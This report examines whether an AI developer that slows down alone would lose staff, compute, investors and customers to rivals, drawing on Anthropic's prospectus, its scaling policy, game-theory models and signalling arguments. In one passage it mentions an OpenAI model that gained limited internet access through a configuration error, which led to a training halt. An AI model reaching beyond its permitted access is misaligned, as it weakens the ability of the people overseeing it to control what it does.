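# Would an AI developer that slows down lose its researchers, compute and investors to rivals?

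## What an AI developer needs to keep going, and what slowing down means

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best known. In 2026 leading figures at several of these companies publicly warned that AI was advancing faster than the work of making it safe, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic held back part of their own development. Axios wrote in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that these companies risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control of their systems if they press ahead.

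People disagree about whether an AI company can slow down alone. One view, which this report calls the flight argument, is that doing so is self-defeating because staff, compute, money and customers move to faster rivals, where the work continues. Others doubt that so much would move, or think it depends on how the company slows down. In this report, a slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of training or releasing more capable models, and a pause is a slowdown in which some of that work stops. Either is unilateral if one developer does it without an agreement that its rivals will do the same.

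### The four things a developer depends on

A frontier developer does two kinds of computing. Training creates a model by using large clusters of chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. The developer first trains the model on huge amounts of text and other data (pretraining), then rewards it for doing tasks well (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the finished model for users, which earns the revenue. Both use much of the same hardware and electricity, so using more for one leaves less for the other.

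Few people know how to do this work, compared with the amount of money that depends on them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public). Its revenue over the preceding twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee. Only some of those employees are researchers who plan and run the training of new models.

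Such companies pay their researchers partly in shares. These shares vest over time, meaning that employees come to own them gradually, usually by staying for a set period, and give up the remainder if they leave early. Unvested shares therefore give a researcher a reason to stay, which becomes stronger or weaker with the share price. Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they aren't traded on a stock exchange, so some companies arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees can sell shares to investors. Anthropic's staff can now also sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where the company listed on 19 November 2026. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), though most existing holders face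 restrictions for up to 180 days.

Computing capacity, or compute, is the largest expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. It also explains that this spending is hard to adjust because a developer must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. By its November filing, Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

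No developer could have signed contracts on that scale out of its past earnings, so developers depend on outside capital. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Investors covered the difference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, takes these figures from accounts that the reporter Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified; OpenAI has not filed them. Anthropic is closer to covering its own costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, The Tech Portal reported. It still raised $65 billion privately in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and another $81.3 billion in its November share sale.

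(Anthropic's headline loss for the first half of 2026, $80.7 billion, is a poor guide to its need for cash. Of that sum, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on financial instruments that investors can convert into shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) traces the charge mainly to the rise in the company's own valuation.)

An AI developer also needs paying customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models by usage. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, but the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) also reports the company's warning that large customers could cut or stop their spending.

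Reports on these companies often give revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. In a fast-growing business, the run rate is far higher than the revenue booked over the past year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives a run rate of about $68 billion, but the company had booked about $35 billion over the preceding twelve months. If customers leave, a run rate can fall as quickly as it rose.

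Each of the four supports the others. Researchers and compute together produce a better model, which brings in customers. Their payments cover part of the compute bill and persuade investors that the company will grow, and the company uses the investors' money to reserve more compute. A rising valuation helps keep researchers by making their shares worth more, and good researchers also tend to want the largest clusters to work with. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* quotes that passage and reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

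A developer that delays its next model may lose some customers, then some of its investors' confidence, and then the means to keep its staff and its place in the queue for chips. Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. That warning should carry somewhat less weight because companies have legal reasons to list in a prospectus almost anything that might go wrong.

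It is less clear how quickly one loss would lead to the next. Customers who pay by use can cut their spending within days, but employees' shares vest over years and some compute contracts run for a decade. A pause of a few weeks might end before most of these losses occurred.

### Companies that live on AI and companies that do not

The main American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

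OpenAI and Anthropic have no large business other than AI, so almost all the money they spend comes from selling it or from investors who expect them to sell more. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so anyone can see how investors react to a delay, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and still raises money privately.

Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising, and that income pays for their AI research whether or not their latest model succeeds. If Google held back a Gemini model for six months, it could still pay its researchers in shares whose value depends largely on search advertising. It could use idle chips for its other products or rent them to its cloud customers. It would not need to persuade outside investors to fund the next training run. A diversified company can therefore slow down more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can. This does not make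 it more willing to do so, and the same income lets it hire researchers and win customers from a smaller rival that slows down.

The two groups are not fully separate, because the large companies have invested in the small ones. At the price of the November share sale, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Both companies and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, as Hindustan Times found in the prospectus. If Anthropic slowed down and its customers switched to Gemini, Google would gain revenue, but its stake in Anthropic would lose value. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

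### Forms of slowdown

A developer can slow down at several points between first planning a model and selling it, and what it loses depends on which point it chooses. People on both sides of the argument speak of these choices as if they were one act.

An AI developer can slow down by stopping a training run or declining to start one. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after one of them gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October. It also stopped using those models internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's existing models stayed available throughout.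 A company in that position keeps earning money from its existing models but loses time on the next one, and six weeks is a noticeable part of a lead that Amodei measures in months.

A pause can also cover only part of a developer's training. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks only on models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

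A developer can also finish a model and then withhold it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. A company that does this has already paid for the training and gives up the sales. But it keeps what it learned from building the model, and could use the model internally if it judged that safe.

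Delaying or restricting a release is a milder step, in which a model reaches some users or some uses later than it could have. Anthropic has postponed the full deployment of one frontier model among its own staff. It has also set a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help build its successors. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and has said that the company may lengthen its own. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, after updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

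A developer can also slow down by moving staff from capability work, which makes models more able, to safety work. Outsiders are least likely to notice this form of slowing down. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, when it announced in November that more than 100 others would follow. Some senior technical leaders are among them, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, though presumably a larger share of the teams they leave. Such a move takes nothing away from customers and leaves no chips idle. It also keeps the researchers at the company, which matters a good deal if they might otherwise join a rival.

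Last, a developer could stop all capability work indefinitely, which no frontier developer has done. Amodei rejects this option for now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop", though that promise has not been tested.

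The pauses in training so far have been short. OpenAI's lasted eleven days in September and two weeks in August, apart from the large run that it kept on hold. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and the company has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. The argument that researchers, compute and investors would move to rivals is strongest for a developer that gives up the frontier for a year or longer, but there is no direct evidence about that case.

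## The case that a developer that slows down alone loses its people and money

People usually make the case that a developer that slows down alone will lose its people and money in a sentence or two. In a typical version, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win more customers, more investors and the best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

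That short version combines several claims that need different evidence. Put in full, and as strongly as possible, the argument has eight premises:

1. Rivals continue. When one frontier developer slows down, the others go on training and releasing models at their old pace.
2. The developer's models fall behind. Leads are so short that a delay of a few months can cost a company its place at the front.
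3. Customers leave for the better models.
4. Revenue drops, and the company's valuation drops with it, because investors had paid for growth.
5. Researchers leave. Their shares are worth less, and the most ambitious of them want to work on the best models.
6. The developer can no longer pay for its compute, because it booked the capacity years ahead and investors won't cover the shortfall.
7. Its safety research and its influence shrink too. Safety researchers need frontier models and compute, and governments and other companies listen less to a developer that has dropped back.
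8. Rivals gain what it lost. The researchers, chips, customers and money end up with companies that are still racing.

If the first six claims are true, a company that slows down alone would lose a lot, but it might accept the loss for the sake of a safer world. Proponents of the flight argument reply that the loss wouldn't make the world safer, because the company's own safety work would shrink and less careful developers would advance AI about as fast as before.

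### How one loss leads to the next

The losses also reinforce one another. A developer that loses researchers takes longer to finish its next model, so more customers leave, its shares fall further and the remaining researchers have less reason to stay. Take-or-pay contracts make this worse because the compute bill doesn't shrink when revenue does. The developer then has to cut spending it has not yet committed to, such as new staff and capacity for its next model.

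A developer could start losing investors and researchers on the day it announces a slowdown, before any rival has released a better model, if enough of them expect others to leave. This would be similar to a bank run. An investor who thinks other investors will sell has a reason to sell first, and a researcher who expects the best colleagues to go may start answering recruiters' messages.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This gives some idea of how quickly models age, but it doesn't show that a company with nothing new for six months would lose most of its income. Customers moved to the newest Claude models partly because Anthropic offered them, and many might have kept paying for the older ones if it had not.

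Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a developer that delays may fall further behind. According to thezvi, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Suppose two equally matched developers improve at a speed that depends only on how good their current models are. If one stops for six weeks and then resumes, it stays six weeks behind the other, however fast progress becomes. The difference between their models grows if progress is accelerating, because six weeks of progress then amounts to more than it used to. But the lag itself lengthens only if the developer that paused loses something besides time, such as researchers, compute or money. The downward spiral in the flight argument therefore depends on people and money leaving.

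### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic has written this kind of reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has used since September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks from its models. The early versions consisted of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would not train or deploy it without stricter safeguards, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause.

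Anthropic at first treated the risk of losing customers as a reason to trust its promise. In May 2025, it argued that the policy gave it a financial motive to finish its safety measures on time, because it could not release new models without them, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Nine months later, it cited competitive pressure as part of its case for withdrawing the promise.

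In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

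Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes AI risk as a collective action problem because the total risk depends on what all developers do, so no single developer can bring it down to a safe level. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the industry recommendations alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise because of a forecast, without having lost ground through a pause.

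Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so it could seldom show other companies or governments that a model had crossed a threshold. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for more capable models. On this last point it cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. None of the three reasons was that staff or investors would leave.

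This last reason is relevant to pausing, but it has little to do with losing researchers, compute or investors to rivals. A company that promises to stop until it meets a condition, and later finds that it cannot do so alone, has promised to stop indefinitely. Anthropic reported that when safeguards were within its reach, it had introduced them alone at reasonable cost.

The policy still requires Anthropic to pause when it is well ahead. If the company has built, or is about to build, what it defines as a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The definition sets a high bar. Roughly, the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and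 engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have at least doubled for reasons that probably include automated research.

Anthropic has also committed to match its competitors' safety measures, and to delay until it does, if all competitors that have such models or soon will can show that they have contained the risk. It made explicit in an April revision that it may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

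Anthropic must therefore slow down alone only when its rivals are far behind, and may carry on when it would lose most by stopping. If two developers with this rule were level, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to stop unless its competitors already had strong safeguards. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

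### What developers say about acting alone

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who accept no such limits, Yeni Şafak reports. It also listed failing to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, cite analysts and experts who doubt that any leading laboratory would slow down, because a company's valuation can change with each release.

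The prospectus also shows that Anthropic then intended to do little alone. thezvi concludes from it that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but wants any other pacing to apply across the industry. thezvi also finds that Anthropic downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares would be expected to do this, so the prospectus may understate how much Anthropic would give up.

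Amodei (2026) had publicly made the same distinction a month earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee, limiting the pace of progress across companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, and the evaluators need not delay a model. Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He evidently thinks that a company that paced itself without the others would lose some of that advantage. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he published the essay.

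By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining without any matching promise from its rivals, and Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted this, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race. In his second essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that it has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it has not.

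This delay is hard to reconcile with the view that every unilateral slowdown is self-defeating. Anthropic seems to believe that a company can slow down alone for some weeks, but needs its rivals' agreement to do so for much longer.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that the company could coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but that agreement might be difficult because competitors could refuse. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must settle the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet OpenAI, like Anthropic, has been willing to stop briefly on its own, and it halted some of its training in August and again in September.

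Employees make the argument too. In July, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They reason that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so they too have a financial interest.

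Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whether or not the other stops, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. Anthropic described its own preferences differently in June, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. A pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University's summary of the same essay.

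Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, have separated these cases in a formal model of a race between two sides. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes it. What each side does depends on four quantities:

- the gap between their capabilities
- the size of the winner's advantage
- the cost of losing control of the AI, which can exceed the value of winning
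- how uncertain they are that there is a prize to win

Depending on the values, both sides pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up, or both would prefer to pause but each fears being the only one. Anthropic says it is in the last situation. If that is right, it needs a way to check that the others have stopped. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would instead need someone to force them to stop.

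An agreement might also be illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from cooperating even where this would clearly do good, and Amodei wants government support for the same reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that after Amodei's first essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is so difficult and asks why a handful of chief executives who all warn of the danger could not agree among themselves.

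### A scenario with a number in it

Developers have not said how quickly one that slowed down alone would lose its money. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, gave a figure in an April 2026 online discussion of a short story in which Anthropic stops training new models and governments quickly support it. Kwa objected that Anthropic's safety research would basically collapse because the company could no longer afford the compute. He then outlined a more competent pause.

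In his version, Anthropic has a two-month lead when its researchers find that its best model is dangerous and that the next would be worse. Its policy obliges it to hold back while the lead lasts. The company is losing perhaps $2 billion of valuation a day, so it tries the cheapest repairs first, then more expensive ones, such as having three copies of an older model watch each copy of the new one. Nothing works reliably. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem. With a month of the lead left, everyone is eager to release one of the half-repaired models.

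Kwa suggests that Amodei might then decide to pause indefinitely. The company would take its evidence to other developers, the US Congress and the United Nations, and try to persuade them that nobody can yet build such models safely. It might even attract enough funding to continue its safety research.

Kwa's figure of $2 billion a day is a guess, and he gave no calculation for it. He was also describing a crisis in which the company has a dangerous model, so the slowdown would not account for the whole loss. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so the loss would be about half a percent of its value a day, or nearly a third over two months. Anthropic reached $2 trillion on the stock market in November, and $2 billion is a tenth of a percent of that, less than most shares move on an ordinary day.

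His worry about safety research doesn't depend on the figure. The story's author replied that experiments on existing models should cost far less than large training runs. The lower cost would help only while customers still paid for those models.

### Which premises can fail separately

All eight premises are claims about what people and companies would do, so evidence can count for or against each one. They are also less closely linked than they look in a list.

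The claim that rivals continue developing models has the most support. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. But Anthropic did not announce its delay until 30 November, so these releases show the rivals' normal pace, not their response to a competitor slowing down.

Customers may stay with a developer after a rival releases a newer model. thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model but kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, finding the newer model smarter but in many ways less useful. This is only one user's experience.

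Researchers might leave even if customers stayed. Someone who joined a company to train the most capable model in the world could quit over a six-month pause even while the company's revenue was still rising. Researchers could also stay while customers left, if they approved of the pause and were willing to wait for their shares to recover.

A company with savings can keep paying for compute after its income falls. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Its safety research could even grow during a slowdown, at least for a time, because the company can move people and chips from work on new capabilities to safety.

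A developer's losses also don't automatically become its rivals' gains. A researcher who resigns may start a small company or stop working on AI. A rival that is short of chips cannot take on many new customers. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it lacked the capacity. A slowdown could ruin the developer and still slow AI progress somewhat.

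A unilateral pause could do little to slow the frontier even if the developer lost no people or money to rivals. If a rival is only two months behind and keeps working at its usual speed, it will reach the same point two months later.

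## The case that restraint keeps them, and the view that it depends

The opposing case starts with recruitment. In his second essay, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

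If he is right, people may move towards a developer that slows down. Researchers who worry about AI would rather work for a company that acts on their concerns, and businesses that give an AI model access to their code and customer records also have reason to prefer a careful supplier. Some staff at rival companies already want to go slower. Axios reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who believes that seems unlikely to resign because their employer has slowed down, although Gao was asking for coordination, not for OpenAI to slow down first.

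Amodei's evidence is weaker than it sounds. thezvi points out that candidates need to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they have a reason to praise its good practices whatever attracted them. Anthropic was also growing quickly and building some of the best models during most of this time. A recruit who chose it for its caution gave up little, so we can't infer from that choice whether the same person would stay if the company fell six months behind. Amodei himself says that the race to the top works better for a company that is leading.

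Staff also have to believe that the caution will last. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argued that the company now offered "no commitments, only statements of intent", which people could trust or not. A researcher who joined because of the old promise would probably find an actual pause more convincing than another policy document.

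### A pause as a costly signal

Supporters of a unilateral pause also argue that it would change what other people believe. Companies that sell AI often warn about its dangers, but warnings alone require no sacrifice. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused it of warning about the end of humanity and racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said that the company was discussing an option it did not plan to take. Both reactions appear in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that the company proposing a slowdown was winning the race; it would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together.

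A signal is credible when it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't mean it wouldn't make. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue loses months to them, and it would have little reason to accept that if it thought the danger was exaggerated. Governments and other developers would therefore learn something about its beliefs from the pause that they couldn't learn from an essay.

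Whether this would change a rival's behaviour depends on what the rival wants. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race to build superintelligent AI, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects the second to rush, it has good reason to rush too. If it expects the second to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so it may well prefer to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is easier to reach in it than in a prisoner's dilemma.

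Suppose the first country cares only about avoiding extinction and is sure to win if it rushes. Let *p* be the probability that the second country holds back. The first country's risk of extinction is then 0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) if it holds back and 0.5 if it rushes, so holding back is safer whenever *p* is above 0.2. A country that also wants to win for its own sake would need a higher *p* to justify holding back.

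A costly pause could raise *p*, which might change the outcome in a stag hunt but would not in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith does not claim that AI development is a stag hunt. He notes that a competitor that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does, and proof that Anthropic is sincere would not change that.

The record so far is mixed. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators in a September essay, Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto. So a rival can follow a unilateral step, at least one that doesn't delay any model. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Hours after Anthropic announced its training delay in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. It proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans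 a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Proposing future rules requires much less of OpenAI than delaying a training run would.

Lawfare cites an older failure, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, though, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading developer made a substantial sacrifice.

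The two arguments for restraint are in tension. If caution wins so much trust that the developer loses nothing by pausing, the pause is not a costly signal. Both arguments can hold only if the developer gives up something outsiders can see, such as part of its lead, but keeps the people and money it needs.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay meets the first of those conditions. Nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see when pretraining really begins, and new versions of Fable and Mythos had gone on sale on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Still, there is little sign that investors punished the company. That gives some support to the view that a developer can slow down without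 losing investors, but it also makes it less likely that rivals will see the delay as a costly commitment.

### A proposal for three months

In June 2026 a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, proposed a plan based on the signalling argument. Anthropic would stop improving its models' capabilities for, say, three months and put all its resources into safety. It would let outsiders verify this, state publicly that somebody might soon build an uncontrollable AI by accident, and ask the other laboratories to join.

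The author expected great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both said roughly that they would stop if the others did. Meta, Musk's company and the Chinese developers might carry on, but the author thought they could not catch up much in three months. The author was also fairly relaxed about investors. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose, and this had apparently helped the company more than it hurt.

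One reader objected that, before the Pentagon dispute, it would have been fairly easy to explain how Anthropic could refuse and keep its revenue, but much harder to explain how it could do so after stopping all work on improving its models. This seems right. By refusing a contract term, Anthropic risked losing one customer but left the product unchanged for everyone else, some of whom may have liked the company better for it. Halting all improvement would affect what every customer can buy next.

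Other readers doubted that this move would work politically. One argued that Anthropic can make it only once and that a global pause would be very unlikely to follow, so the company should keep gaining market share and talent and use its position to influence governments. Another thought a pause would work better later, when researchers at more laboratories are worried.

The author replied that it hardly matters who leads. If alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is easy enough for a smart AI to solve, any leader will solve it, since none wants to lose control of its own systems. If it is very hard, Anthropic will fail like the rest. But this argument omits the case in between, where a careful developer would succeed and a hurried one would not. Much of Anthropic's reason for staying in the race depends on that case.

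They also disagreed about why governments had paid attention when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring. The author credited the decision itself. A reader answered that politicians would mostly have dismissed it as arrogance or hype if financial institutions with large security budgets had not also been telling the US Treasury that the model was a big deal. Even when a sacrifice shows that a developer is sincere, governments need other evidence that it is right.

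### A fictional pause, and the argument about evidence

Two months earlier, Ruby had imagined what such a pause might look like in *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story written as a news report. Both the pause and the market figures in it are invented. The story led Thomas Kwa to sketch his own version of a pause.

In the story, Anthropic sets no date for resuming training but keeps selling its existing products. Trading in its private shares freezes, and analysts think the company may have lost $150–250 billion in value. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, fall 8.3%. Several employees interview at OpenAI and other laboratories. One engineer wants to leave because he can't bear to sit by while others build the technology. Some colleagues grieve over their shares but accept the decision. Within days, five countries call for emergency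 negotiations and China expresses deep concern, but the rival companies continue their work.

So even a story written to defend a pause has staff and money leaving. In the discussion below it, Ruby said the story was meant to challenge the claim that pausing alone would do nothing, and did not expect everything to turn out well. Ruby put the chance of adequate legislation below 50%, even if governments made a serious effort.

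The most persuasive objection concerned the reason for the pause, which Anthropic's official statement in the story explains only with a vague sentence about safety techniques that are not yet adequate. A reader replied that if newspapers are asking why a company paused, it has already failed. Amodei has written that much more drastic action would depend on stronger evidence of concrete danger, so a real pause would presumably follow a specific discovery that also alarmed experts elsewhere. The company would have to show them that discovery. The reader pointed to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 without giving an explanation that powerful people accepted.

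Ruby answered that the story was about how the world would respond if Anthropic paused. But Kwa pointed out that the response depends on the evidence Anthropic gives. If it paused without giving any, he would think it was acting irrationally. Ruby agreed that the pause in the story needed a better motive but doubted that Anthropic would publish one, because it has always been secretive.

Publishing detailed evidence of a dangerous capability could help another developer build it. Anthropic could instead show the details only to government testers and outside evaluators and let them publish a judgement, which is close to what Kwa proposed. That would probably also help Anthropic keep its staff and investors. An employee whose shares have just lost half their value is more likely to stay if an independent expert confirms that there was a good reason to slow down.

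### What the losses might depend on

The third view is that both sides generalise too much. A developer might lose very little in one kind of slowdown and nearly everything in another. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer is far enough ahead to slow down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows down knowing that others will overtake it. A developer burning a lead should lose much less, because customers and ambitious researchers have no rival with a better model to move to. But this protection lasts only as long as the lead, and a three-month pause could use up a typical American developer's entire lead.

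A longer pause does a developer more harm, because rivals have more time to pass it and its staff have more time to look at other offers. An open-ended pause is probably worse than a fixed one of the same length, since nobody can tell investors when growth will resume. But short pauses also achieve little. Amodei wrote in his first essay that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Even one year is more than eight times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and he was describing a slowdown shared by all the leading developers.

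A developer also loses less from a narrow slowdown than from a broad one. According to UA.News, Anthropic has continued smaller research projects during its delay, and Amodei acknowledges that these will make up for some of the lost time. Customers notice nothing at first, and researchers still have experiments to run. But a narrow pause is also a weaker signal, because the developer gives up less and outsiders can less easily see what has stopped.

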